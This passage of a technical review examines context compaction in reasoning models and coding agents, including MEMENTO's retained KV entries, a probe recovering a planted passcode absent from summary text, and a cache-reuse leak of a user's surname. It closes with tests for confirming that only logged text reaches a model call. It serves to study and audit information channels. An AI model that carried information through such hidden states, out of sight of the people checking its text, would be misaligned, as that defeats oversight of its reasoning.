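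The timing of the summaries had a similar but smaller effect. Forcing a summary every 5,000 tokens lowered the AIME 2024 score by about one point before reinforcement learning and 2.5 points afterwards. Each score averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and the one-point difference could be noise.

### Restarts without any training

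Aghajohari and colleagues found that some models can handle restarts without extra training or prompting. With 8,000-token chunks, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its full-context accuracy across their tests. The prompted restarts in *InftyThink*, which used a version of the same model, did less well. The likely reason is the form of the carried text. The model has rarely seen a summary in its prompt, whereas the last 4,000 tokens of its own reasoning look like ordinary text to continue. Those tokens can also hold far more detail than a summary.

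Larger models gave similar results. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B almost matched its full-context accuracy, and Qwen3-30B-A3B matched or exceeded it. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B's majority answer was right on 161 questions with restarts and 159 without. Qwen3-30B-A3B's was right on 138 both ways. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, both models were less accurate than with full context.

After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model with restarts matched or beat a model that had the same training and the same budget of 24,000 tokens but kept its full context. The difference grew when both could use more tokens at test time. The full-context model stopped improving at about the length it had trained on, while the restarting model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. The restarting model solved some AIME 2025 problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens. Each call handled at most about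 8,000 tokens plus the question, so it stayed within the lengths used in training however long the whole run became.

In *Accordion-Thinking*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) test one set of weights in two modes. In Unfold mode, the model keeps all its reasoning. In Fold mode, it writes a summary after each step, and the system then removes the detailed reasoning but keeps the question and every earlier summary. Fold mode did worse at first, but the gap narrowed and eventually disappeared when the team trained a model in both modes together by reinforcement learning.

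This is the most direct comparison of the three, because training differences cannot explain a gap between two modes of the same model. However, it may not measure what is lost when only text is passed on. Yang and colleagues define Fold mode as removing the detailed reasoning from the KV cache, which would let the summaries keep their old cache entries. But generation stops after each summary, and the fine-tuning data present earlier summaries as input, which suggests that the model restarts from the text. If the old entries do survive, the gap closes because the summaries and their hidden states are enough together, and the words alone might not be.

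### How much has to stay in the context

Nearly all of these tests use problems in which a few intermediate results are enough to continue. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would make their method fail and chose crosswords, where the model has to remember the grid and every word it has filled in. Restarts did about as well as full context on 7 × 7 puzzles, but on 14 × 14 puzzles both large models did worse with restarts, although they still solved some. If the model finds a word early and doesn't repeat it in the carried text, it loses the word and has to solve the clue again.

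*PENCIL* (2025) gives a clearer account of what a model can discard. The model marks the start of a piece of work, writes its thoughts, marks the start of the answer, writes the answer and marks the end. The program then deletes the markers and the thoughts, which shortens the sequence from *C T A* to *C A*, where *C* is the earlier context, *T* the thoughts and *A* the answer. Pieces of work can contain smaller ones. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) compares this to a call stack, the list a computer keeps of tasks it has begun but not finished, and combines the deletion rule with an external memory.

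In principle, the context then has to hold only the unfinished work. Suppose a model adds 1,024 numbers by splitting them in half, adding up each half in the same way and then adding the two results. It makes 1,023 additions, which all stay in the context if nothing is erased. If the model erases the working behind each finished subtotal, it needs to hold only about ten subtotals at a time, besides the numbers themselves. Yang, Srebro and Li proved a similar saving for models that call themselves on subtasks.

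Discarding text safely requires knowing what the rest of the work will need. The sum needs only its subtotals, so the working can be discarded, but in a crossword any letter may matter later. *PENCIL* also defines the next token as a function of the shortened sequence alone, so an exact implementation has to re-encode *A* without *T*, as in a restart. Keeping the old KV entries for *A* would let some information from *T* affect later tokens.

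### What deployed coding agents pass on

Coding agents constantly run into this problem because their tools' output fills the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model takes the conversation as input and outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a test. Codex carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these calls.

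In an early version of Codex, users typed a command to compact the conversation. The program then asked the model for a summary and used it as the new input. OpenAI's servers reuse stored states only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. The model wrote the summary at the end of a long conversation that the new prompt leaves out, so the server has to re-encode the summary.

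Codex now compacts automatically when the conversation passes a set length. A service on OpenAI's servers returns a shorter list of items to replace the conversation. One item has encrypted content that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".

This wording leaves it unclear whether the content is text. Researchers often use "latent" for hidden vectors, but the word could also loosely describe a written summary. The encryption is not evidence either way, because OpenAI also encrypts the model's ordinary reasoning when it passes through the user's computer. A complete KV cache seems unlikely because of its size. Codex sends everything the server needs with each request, and the cache entries for a thousand tokens would take up about 147 megabytes in a model the size of Qwen3-8B. Either a small set of learned vectors or a page of text would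 be practical. The item is a token bottleneck for the conversation it replaces if it is text, even though outsiders cannot read it, but not if it contains vectors.

Tirmazi and colleagues examined version 0.125.0 of Codex, whose code is public. They describe only the older method, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the history, and say this method works the same way with any model. Perhaps Codex uses the special service only where a server offers it, which would explain why the two accounts differ.

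Their survey covers several other agents:

- Gemini CLI, from Google, asks the model for a structured summary when the context reaches a chosen percentage of its limit.
- Claude Code, from Anthropic, first tries cheaper steps, such as shortening large tool outputs, and summarises only if these are not enough.
- OpenCode, an open-source agent, can delete the outputs of old tool calls and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

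Anthropic also offers compaction as a service for other developers' agents, and it returns the summary as readable text.

Compaction usually keeps the instructions word for word. In *AgentGA* (2026), a system that evolves solutions to coding tasks, compaction starts when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens or after 100 steps, with a target of 40,000 tokens. The program always keeps the system prompt, the task and the last three turns. Before the program drops older turns, the agent updates a notes file with what they contained. The full transcript stays on disk.

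A coding agent can also learn about work that the summary leaves out by rereading the code it wrote an hour ago or running the tests again. The summary is therefore not a causal cut even for the discarded conversation, which can still affect the agent through these files. Tool results arrive as text, though, so a complete log of the agent's inputs would still contain everything that crossed the restart.

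An agent could avoid relying on old summaries by making a new one from the full transcript each time, but this is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token transcript would cost $13 at the prices of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, and take about 26 minutes to write. Agents therefore carry the old summary forward, and the next compaction summarises text that includes it. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

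### Later questions that no short summary can serve

A summary has to be written before the next request arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a theorem about this constraint. In their setup, a writer turns the history *X* into a message of at most *B* bits without knowing the later question *q*. A reader then has to answer *q* using only the message.

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies the same arrangement. Alice knows *X* and sends one message to Bob, who knows *q* and has to give the answer. The one-way communication complexity R(ε) is the length of the shortest message that keeps the expected error at or below ε for every *X* and every *q*. The theorem is

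smallest possible *B* for error ε = R(ε).

The same equation holds for the average error when histories and questions come from a known distribution. The equation holds because a writer and a reader are the same pair of functions as Alice and Bob, so any method for one problem also works for the other, with the same message length and error. This is useful because every lower bound that researchers have already proved for R also applies to summaries, whoever writes them and however capable the reader is.

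A small example shows how such a bound arises. Suppose an agent checks which of eight software packages a project uses, and a user may later ask about any one of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of packages. The number of different messages with at most seven bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255.

With a limit of seven bits, at least two sets must therefore produce the same message. These two sets differ in at least one package. If the user asks about that package, the reader gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. So no summary of seven bits or fewer lets the reader answer every question correctly. Eight bits are enough, with one bit for each package.

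If the writer had known which package the user would ask about, it would have needed only one bit to record whether the project uses that package. It needed the other seven bits because the question could be about any of the packages.

Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether any of a project's packages appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. If the project uses *N* packages out of *U*, answering every such question correctly takes at least *N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits. For 300 packages out of about a million, that is about 3,500 bits, while a plain list of their numbers would take 6,000. A summary such as "the project uses about 300 packages, mostly for web services" can't answer these questions, and one that could would have to contain more or less the whole list of the project's packages.

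Allowing a few errors does not help much when the list of flawed packages is long. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that never misses an item stored in it but sometimes reports one that isn't there. If it wrongly reports 1% of absent items and the user checks 100 flawed packages that the project doesn't use, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Another result compares writing a new text with selecting parts of the old one, as agents do when they only delete tool outputs. In the example with eight packages, each of the eight names takes at least three bits to write down. If the user asks for the complete set, a new message needs only eight bits, one for each package, while keeping the names themselves can take 8 × 3 = 24. For *n* packages, the difference is a factor of log₂ *n*. The shorter message is harder to read, because the reader must know the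 order of the packages to interpret a string like 10110010.

The theorem concerns the information that a summary must contain. It doesn't show that a language model can write or read the shortest message that would work. It covers a single compaction, although later ones can only lose more. It also assumes that the reader has only the message and the question, whereas a coding agent that has lost the list of packages can spend some time scanning the project again. If the user said something only once in conversation, such as an instruction to leave a certain file alone, the agent can recover it only from the transcript.

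### What agents lose in practice

Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service on this kind of question. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the context of Claude Opus 4.8. In the instructions for the summary, they explained that the model would later have to tell whether a given address had been on the list, and they asked for whatever form would keep errors lowest. After compaction, they tested the model on 200 addresses, half of which had been on the list.

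After compaction, the model's error rates in three runs were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it was wrong 2% of the time, so compaction caused the loss. The summaries contained about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters. In them, the model described the kinds of address on the list and wrote that it could not store them all. A Bloom filter of the same size would have been wrong about a third of the time.

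This is a hard test for a summary because the addresses follow no rule that could be stated in a sentence, and any of them might come up. Few real tasks are like this. A language model also couldn't easily build a Bloom filter without running code, even if it had thought of one. Tirmazi and colleagues present the result as a snapshot of one service on one task, but it does show that a summary can lose nearly all of a set of facts even when its writer knows what kind of question is coming.

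*CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction in long tasks, includes a case at the opposite extreme. An agent had to identify a mathematician from clues about his career and co-authors, and it already had a strong candidate when its context was compacted. It then continued from two compacted contexts, one associated with DeepSeek V4 Pro and the other with Kimi K3. It confirmed the right answer both times, after two rounds of work from the first and five from the second. *CompAct-Bench* attributes the success to the small amount of information involved and the lack of open questions that a summary could misdescribe.

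Both runs count as successes, although one took more than twice as many rounds. A benchmark that records only whether the agent finished would miss this difference. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) describes a way to measure it. The model, task, instructions and tools stay the same, and only the context changes. In one condition the program deletes old turns, and in another it replaces them with a summary of the same length that keeps the facts the agent has observed but drops its reasoning. The experimenters then put the lost facts back in a message at the end of the context and count how many of the agent's repeated look-ups disappear, since those were due to the missing facts. Any that remain must have another cause.

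*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses similar controls. Every method compacts at the same trigger and keeps the latest turn word for word, and a reference run keeps the complete history. Neither design isolates the role of hidden states, because every condition supplies the context as text. Both designs measure the loss from what the text leaves out, which is the whole loss for an agent that restarts. A system that keeps old KV entries would need separate tests of the text and the entries.

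## How much accuracy runs through the hidden states that compaction can keep?

MEMENTO, which Microsoft Research released in April 2026, hides a model's finished reasoning but keeps the KV entries of its summary. Kontonis and colleagues tested what these entries contribute by running the same model with them and with new entries recomputed from the summary's words. The model scored 15.3 points lower on a mathematics competition with the new entries. Some of this drop is probably due to lost information, but the team had trained the model only with the old entries, which may also have contributed. No published experiment appears to separate the two causes.

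### How MEMENTO trains a model to summarise

The training data started as 228,000 pieces of reasoning by QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model. A program split each piece into sentences, and a GPT-5 model rated every gap between sentences from 0 (mid-calculation) to 3 (a change of approach). The program then placed block boundaries at highly rated gaps while keeping the blocks similar in length. One model call wrote a summary of each block, and another graded the summary out of ten and listed what was missing. The share of summaries scoring at least 8 rose from 28% for first drafts to 92% after two rounds of feedback.

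In one example, a block works out the chance that two basketball teams are level after six games. The first draft of the summary mentioned a step-by-step method and a 0.6 chance of a home win. The revised version gave the formula, its starting value and the rule for switching the home team. Someone could continue the calculation only from the revised version.

Training had two stages, each with five passes over 31,000 examples. In the first, the model could attend to everything while it learned to write blocks and summaries. In the second, the software hid each block from every token after its summary but left the summary's entries unchanged, as it does when the trained model runs.

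### Accuracy with the old entries kept

Fine-tuning a strong model on another model's reasoning can lower its accuracy, whatever the format, so the team trained control models on the same QwQ-32B reasoning without blocks or summaries. Each cell in the table lists the control's accuracy first, then MEMENTO's. The second column is the average accuracy across eleven mathematics contests, including AIME 2026. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

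| Model | AIME 2026 | Eleven contests | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% → 57.3% | 49.2% → 45.1% | 89.7% → 90.1% | 57.8% → 55.8% | 70.0% → 66.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 69.8% → 67.6% | 51.4% → 48.7% | 90.6% → 89.7% | 64.1% → 61.6% | 65.0% → 61.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.1% → 72.6% | 58.5% → 56.2% | 91.8% → 91.1% | 64.6% → 62.1% | 75.3% → 74.0% |
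| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 59.8% → 55.4% | 48.3% → 48.1% | 90.4% → 91.1% | 45.7% → 49.5% | 58.8% → 56.0% |

Averaged over the five columns, Qwen3-8B lost 3.3 points against its control and 6.3 against the original model. For Qwen3-32B, the losses were 1.7 and 3.5 points. In a post about the work, Kontonis and colleagues attribute the loss primarily to the mismatch between the training text and the models. Based on the controls, the mismatch seems to explain about half of the loss against the original models.

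Hiding the blocks reduced accuracy more in Qwen2.5-7B, which the team first had to teach to reason. The model scored 44.7% on AIME 2024 after learning the format with everything visible, and 32.7% after further training with finished blocks hidden.

The Qwen3 and Phi-4 models mostly became less consistent rather than losing the ability to solve particular problems. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the share they solved at least once was on average only 2.6 points lower than for the original models. On AIME 2026, taking the most common answer from two or three attempts was enough to match the original models' single-attempt accuracy.

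Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.3% to 64.9% on AIME 2026 and from 55.8% to 62.9% on GPQA Diamond. Its average over the five columns was then 1.1 points above the control's. But the control had no reinforcement learning, and Kontonis and colleagues caution in the COLM 2026 version that the comparison is not matched. The original Qwen3-8B still scored higher on the eleven contests (54.3% against 49.4%) and on LiveCodeBench (73.1% against 68.8%).

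The model was rewarded only for correct answers, and it learned to write fewer, longer blocks, which kept more of its reasoning in view. In response, the team limited blocks to 7,000 tokens. All the MEMENTO scores so far, including those after reinforcement learning, come from runs that kept the old entries, so they do not show how well the models could work from the text of the summaries alone.

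### The restart test

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 66.1% on AIME 2024 in its normal mode and 50.8% with a restart after every summary.

Re-encoding a summary doesn't change its words, but the two runs don't share the same text throughout. After the first restart, the model reads different states, so it may write a different second block and then a different second summary. Small losses can therefore build up over a long solution. The 15.3 points measure the effect on the whole solution, which may be larger than the effect of re-encoding any one summary.

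The normal score averages 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, and the restart score averages eight. Fewer attempts make a score noisier but do not push it up or down on average. If we treat the attempts as independent, the standard errors are

√(0.661 × 0.339 / 1,920) ≈ 1.1 points and √(0.508 × 0.492 / 240) ≈ 3.2 points.

The standard error of the difference is then √(1.1² + 3.2²) ≈ 3.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 22 points. The drop on these 30 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance.

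The size of the drop on other problems is less certain. A difference of 15.3 points is between four and five problems out of 30, so a few unusual problems could account for much of it. Kontonis and colleagues do not report the drop for each problem. If those drops had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 30/√30 ≈ 5.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 26 points. The test also covers only one model and one kind of task.

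### Missing information or an unfamiliar input

The sampling error does not indicate what caused the drop. During the second stage of training, every summary that the model read had entries that reflected the hidden block. In the restart test, it read summaries without this extra information, which it had not done during that stage. It might have done better if it had practised on such summaries, even with no more information in their words.

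The fresh pass may also change the summaries' positions. If it numbers positions from the start, the deleted blocks no longer leave gaps, and each summary is closer to the question than it was in training.

A second model could separate these explanations. It would start from the same first-stage checkpoint and use the same examples, but its second stage would use re-encoded summaries. Testing both models in both modes would fill in this table:

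| Second-stage training | Tested with old entries | Tested with re-encoded summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Old entries kept | 66.1% | 50.8% |
| Summaries re-encoded | Not measured | Not measured |

Let *x* be the missing score in the bottom right. The published drop then splits into two parts:

66.1 − 50.8 = (66.1 − *x*) + (*x* − 50.8).

The first part is the accuracy the model still loses after adapting to work from text. The second is the accuracy it recovers by adapting. If *x* were 64%, 2.1 points would remain lost, and the other 13.2 would have come from the lack of training. If *x* were 52%, almost the whole drop would remain.

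The model has to see the block to learn how to summarise it, so training would need a workaround, such as putting each summary into the sequence twice. The model would learn to write the first copy while attending to the block. Later tokens could attend only to the second copy, which could not attend to the block or to the first copy.

Even this experiment would leave one ambiguity, because a model trained with restarts may learn to write fuller summaries as well as to read them better. Holding the text constant would remove the difference in writing. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) does this to study cache compression. It records one complete piece of reasoning from a model with its full cache, then gives the same prompt and reasoning to every compression method, so only the stored states differ. Researchers could replay MEMENTO's blocks and summaries in the same way and compare how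 well each model continues from them.

Another control needs no training. The software could re-encode each summary after an unrelated block of the same length and then hide that block. The summary would keep its position, and its entries would still be computed with a block in view, but they would contain nothing about the original reasoning. However, a summary that doesn't match its block is unusual, so this control could exaggerate the loss.

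Any such test should replace all the summaries' entries together, because the benefit of replacing some entries can depend on whether the others are replaced too. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) studies systems that store passages separately and combine their caches later. On 270 questions, the team replaced the stored entries of the relevant passage with ones from a pass over the whole text. This raised a retention score by 0.11 when the earlier passages kept their separately stored entries, and by 0.25 when those passages also had entries from the full pass.

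The closest published experiment to the missing one is in *Memo* (2025), which trains agents that control a body in an environment. Memo compresses an agent's history into learned vectors and runs them through the model a second time. A variant that skipped the second pass and kept the vectors' original keys and values from each layer did worse. *Memo* suggests that the second pass allows deeper processing and resets the position numbers, which otherwise keep growing. Memo's summaries are vectors, so re-encoding them does not create a token bottleneck, but the result shows that keeping the original keys and values is not always better when the training suits each method.

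The text-based methods discussed earlier give some reason to expect that training would recover part of MEMENTO's drop. For example, a small model that Yan and colleagues trained to restart outperformed its full-context counterpart after reinforcement learning. But their models, data and summaries differ from MEMENTO's, so their scores cannot be used to fill in the table.

### The planted passcode

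Kontonis and colleagues also tested directly whether a summary's entries contain information that its words leave out. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing solutions to AIME 2025 problems, and the summaries did not mention it. They trained a small neural network (a probe) to predict each digit from a summary's keys and values. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising whole codes.

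The table shows the probe's accuracy for the summary of the second block, which the model wrote with the passcode in view, and for the next summary, which it wrote after the software had hidden that block. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Entries given to the probe | Summary of the block with the passcode | Next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4th layer | 51.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, last layer | 64.9% | 26.5% |
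| Qwen3-8B, both layers | 65.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 4th layer | 53.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, last layer | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, both layers | 71.2% | 23.0% |

As a check, the team ran the probe on the first summary, which comes before the passcode and so cannot depend on it. The probe scored 10.8% and 10.7%, close to chance.

These percentages are for single digits. If errors on different digits were independent, the probe would recover all five digits from Qwen3-8B's first affected summary about 12% of the time, and from the next summary about once in 740 attempts. We can also convert the accuracy into bits. If the probe gets a share *p* of the digits right, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for the information about each digit:

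I ≥ log₂ 10 − H(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂ 9,

where H(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. For Qwen3-8B, the first affected summary holds at least 1.29 bits per digit, or about 6.4 of the passcode's 16.6 bits. The next summary holds at least 0.8 bits in total. A better probe might find more, but what this one found in the second case is less than the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

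The layer results fit the rule that information moves up a layer each time it passes from one position to another. The next summary can't attend to the passcode itself, only to states that already contain information about it, such as those of the previous summary. The information therefore has to move twice, first into those states and then into the next summary, and it has had little opportunity to do both by the fourth layer.

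The team repeated the test with a toy model of four layers and 810,000 parameters. Each sequence had ten blocks, each with five random digits and a running total. The probe on the last layer recovered 26.2% of the hidden digits at the next summary and 21.4% at the one after that. Seven blocks later, its accuracy was still about 1.3 times chance. The first affected summary stays visible to every later token, so the information does not have to pass through the summaries in between.

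If the toy model's summaries are these running totals, some of the information about the hidden digits could come from the summaries' text. Subtracting one total from the next gives the sum of the hidden digits, which makes some digits more likely than others. The probe also scored 13.1% at the first layer, where the hidden block could have affected a later summary only through visible text. The Qwen tests do not have this problem because the passcode was unrelated to the summaries.

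Training did not increase the toy model's leakage. As the model's accuracy on the task rose from 77% to 95%, the probe's accuracy stayed between 17% and 19%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the side channel comes from the architecture and is not something the model learns. The result supports the first part of this claim, since any summary written with a block in view can absorb information about it. There is less support for the second part, because the model was already fairly good at its task when the comparison began, and its training did not specifically reward using hidden information. They leave open in their post how far the channel could be pushed, especially with reinforcement learning.

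### Information that the model uses

A probe shows that another network can learn to extract the information, but not that the model itself uses it. The passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics problems, so using it would not have helped the model solve them. The restart test shows that replacing the entries changes the model's behavior, but it does not identify which information was responsible. The old entries may have held omitted facts, results the model had computed in advance, or just a tendency to continue in a certain way.

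A more informative test would hide a fact, ask the model a question that depends on it, and compare the model's answers when the later states are kept and when they are recomputed. If the model could answer with the kept states but not the recomputed ones, the information it needed would exist only in the kept states.

The text in such a test needs care because recomputing the states does not change the words. In one test in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), the text assigns a route to each of two zones, names a zone, states the resulting route and later changes the zone. The software hides the old zone and recomputes all the later states, but it leaves the sentence with the old route in place, so the model may still be able to work out the old zone. A restart also removes what the old states hold about a deleted passage but leaves any conclusions the model has already written down.

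Models may routinely store such conclusions at later positions. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) describes earlier work, *Models Take Notes*, which found that models draw conclusions when they first process a text and save them in the states of later tokens. Researchers could edit these saved conclusions or move them to another context. If models do this, deleting a passage but keeping the later states could leave conclusions drawn from it available to the model.

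### Handing over a cache instead of text

Other researchers deliberately pass a cache from one model call to another. This is simplest between copies of one model, since their keys and values have the same meaning. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes joining the first agent's cache entries to those of the second agent's instructions at each layer, and adjusting the position encoding so that the combined cache forms one continuous sequence. The second agent then generates text as if it had read everything itself.

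Several teams report higher accuracy when agents pass on their caches instead of a written message. LatentMAS, which does this, is 2.8 to 4.6 points more accurate on average across reasoning and coding benchmarks, according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026). The paper's own system, CacheBack, uses the receiver's query to choose which cache entries to send. It beat text by 7.3 to 20.7 points on FanOutQA, where questions need information from many documents, and by 9.3 to 14.7 points on LongBench v2, a benchmark of long inputs. In one set of comparisons, the text version used the same query, so access to the query alone does not explain the gain there.

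*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models need a way to translate the entries. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a network to convert one model's cache and merge it with another's. Its average accuracy was about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a much smaller translator that also works when the two models have different contexts. In early experiments with different contexts, it improved exact-match accuracy by 23% and F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, by 7.5%. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether text was the baseline.

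Some related models need no trained translator. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) takes a weighted average of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes. The combination can outperform both models, but the caches must have the same dimensions.

The two hand-offs often differ in more than their form, so these gains don't necessarily show how much accuracy text loses. Suppose one agent reads a 10,000-word report and sends another agent a 200-word note. If it sends its cache instead, the second agent can attend to states from the whole report. A better answer might then come from a sentence that the note left out, which the second agent could also have found by reading the report. To isolate what the states add, the experimenter would have to compare sending the cache with giving the second agent the full text to re-encode.

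*KVCOMM* (2025) tests agents that share passages of text. The baseline re-encodes every passage for each agent, while KVCOMM saves time by reusing stored entries and adjusting them for the new context. On GSM8K, KVCOMM scored 81.5% with two agents and 79.6% with five, within two points of the baseline. CacheBlend, an earlier way of reusing entries, fell from 82.0% to 57.1%. When the receiver gets the full text, stored entries mainly save computation, and a poor match with the new context can make the answers much worse.

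A cache can also raise accuracy by changing how a model responds. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) gives an example with two versions of a DeepSeek model given the same instructions. The base version usually restated the question and scored 0% with its own cache, but with the Flash version's cache and unchanged weights, it scored 91.15% on texts of 2,000 tokens. The paper attributes the difference to how Flash had processed the context and the response instructions.

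In the same study, with 32,000 tokens of text, reading an older version's cache turned 0.53% of correct answers into wrong ones for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4.22% for GLM-5.3, 26.53% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.30% for a Qwen model. Reading another version's cache is a different mismatch from MEMENTO's restart, but these results show how much the harm from unfamiliar states can vary between models.

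## How can one check that only text got through?

Even if a developer sends only text to a new model call, the call may still use old hidden states. To save computation, serving software often stores KV entries from earlier requests and reuses them when the same text arrives again. Whether this breaks the token bottleneck depends on what must match before the software reuses an entry.

### Old entries in a new call

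Most systems use prefix caching, which reuses cached entries only if all the tokens before them match too. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes a method that divides the prompt into blocks and computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each one. The hash covers the block's own tokens and the previous block's hash, so it depends on every token up to that point. With blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier prompt can reuse two blocks, and the model has to compute the rest.

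Ordinary prefix caching doesn't weaken the bottleneck. Suppose the writer's context holds a system prompt, the question and the reasoning, and the answerer's omits the question. The system prompt's cached entries come before the question, so they can't depend on it. When Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed one field in a prompt, the entries before that field didn't change at all. The reasoning follows different tokens in the two calls, so its cache hashes differ and the model encodes it again.

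Other systems look up a passage by its own tokens, regardless of what came before it. This saves more work when many users ask about the same document, but the stored entries reflect whatever preceded the passage when the model first encoded it. *VLCache* (2025) describes how such systems recompute some entries to limit errors. CacheBlend recomputes entries for the tokens that differ most in the first three layers, while EPIC recomputes them for the first tokens of each passage. The other entries still come from the old context. *KVCOMM* also reuses the entries an agent produces while writing its message, so agents that appear to exchange only messages can share states too.

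Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, noticed a leak while building a system for this kind of reuse with GPT-OSS-120B. They measured it with 100 common surnames, half American and half Japanese. For each one, they sent a prompt containing "My name is" and the surname, then a passage, and kept only the passage's entries. They then sent the passage again without the introduction, let the model use the stored entries, and asked it a question about the passage and what the user's name was.

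For 35 of the 100 surnames, the model gave the right name in at least one of three attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt was between 12% and 35%. When the team built the cache without the introduction, no names appeared.

It is unclear whether the cache held only the passage. Ikeda and colleagues state that it did, but the prompt that built the cache also asked the model to say the name, and in the published version this request sits between the same markers as the passage. If the software stored the request's entries too, the leak would be less surprising, because looking up the name at those positions would help the model answer the request. Ikeda and colleagues call the result an empirical observation and leave a detailed study of cache security outside the paper's scope. In their own system, they now build each document's cache with a separate request that contains no user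 text.

Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of caching a service uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *HijackKV* that the commercial system LMCache already reuses cache entries regardless of what came before them, whereas Ikeda and colleagues describe LMCache as designed mainly for exact prefixes. Checking the quality of the answers may not help either. In the *KV-Repurpose* tests, reuse lowered the score on 2WikiMultihopQA, which combines facts from several documents, from 0.80 to 0.50. But on QASPER, where each question concerns a single paper, the score was 0.42 with or without reuse.

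*Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by using an architecture that encodes each block of text separately. A block's stored states depend only on its own tokens and its position, so deleting one block leaves the others as they would be if it had never been encoded. An ordinary transformer has to re-encode the remaining text to guarantee this. The paper's models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size.

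### What to inspect

The table lists what can reach the second call besides the intended text.

| What to inspect | What it could carry | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text passed | Instructions, file names or timestamps that a program adds | Log the exact tokens that the second call receives |
| KV cache | The writer's entries, or older entries for the same passage | Confirm that reuse requires the whole prefix to match, or turn reuse off |
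| Encrypted items, such as the one Codex uses for compaction | Text or vectors that the user can't read | Find out from the provider what the item contains, or leave it out |
| Recurrent state in hybrid models | A running summary of all earlier tokens, which some layers keep instead of separate KV entries | Reset it, since deleting the question's KV entries leaves it unchanged |
| Tools and files | Notes, databases or web pages that the first call changed | Remove access, or supply a copy made before the first call |

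A vLLM user can also attach a salt to a request. This string is included in the first block's hash, which affects every later block's hash, so only requests with the same salt can share prefix-cache entries. Salts are mainly for privacy, because a fast response could otherwise reveal that someone else had sent the same text. Giving the second call a new salt also prevents it from reusing anything the first call left in the cache.

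An inspection is only as good as the description of the system. Three tests can check how the system behaves in practice.

### Replay the text on a clean server

The first test checks whether the logged text is enough to reproduce the answerer's probabilities:

1. Log the tokens that the answerer received, the answer it gave, and the probability it assigned to each token of the answer.
2. Load the same weights on a server that has handled no other requests, with tools and cache reuse turned off.
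3. Run the logged text and answer through the model in one pass, and record the probabilities again.
4. Compare the difference with the difference between two clean servers.

A simple measure is

*D* = ln *p*(answer on the live system) − ln *p*(answer on the clean server).

Suppose the text for the train problem gives the length of the trip but leaves out the departure time. If the live system assigns "16:15" a probability of 0.6 and the clean server assigns it 0.002, *D* is ln 300, or about 5.7. If two clean servers never differ by more than 0.05 on such answers, something besides the logged text affected the live system.

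Wang and Liu used a similar comparison to check a shortcut that skips most of the computation for stored text. With the shortcut, the model's raw scores for the next token differed from those of a full pass by at most 0.000047, and the highest-scoring token was always the same. Karvonen and colleagues found more noise in ordinary serving, where up to 2% of tokens failed to match on trusted copies of a model.

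A large difference can have causes other than leaked hidden states. The live system may use different numerical precision, a newer version of the weights or an instruction missing from the log. A small difference is informative only if the text leaves the answer open. If the text already contains the answer "16:15", both servers will assign it a high probability whether or not anything else got through. The test also requires the weights, so only the provider can run it on a closed model.

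### Swap the withheld question

The second test applies the definition of a token bottleneck directly: changing the question while holding the text fixed must leave the answer's probabilities unchanged. The writer would normally produce different text for a different question, so the experimenter has to supply it:

1. Choose two questions and a text that could follow either of them.
2. Put the first question and the text into the writer's context, so that the model computes its states for the text with that question in view.
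3. Pass the text to the answerer in the usual way, and record the probabilities of its possible answers.
4. Do the same with the second question, then repeat the run with the first question to measure the noise.
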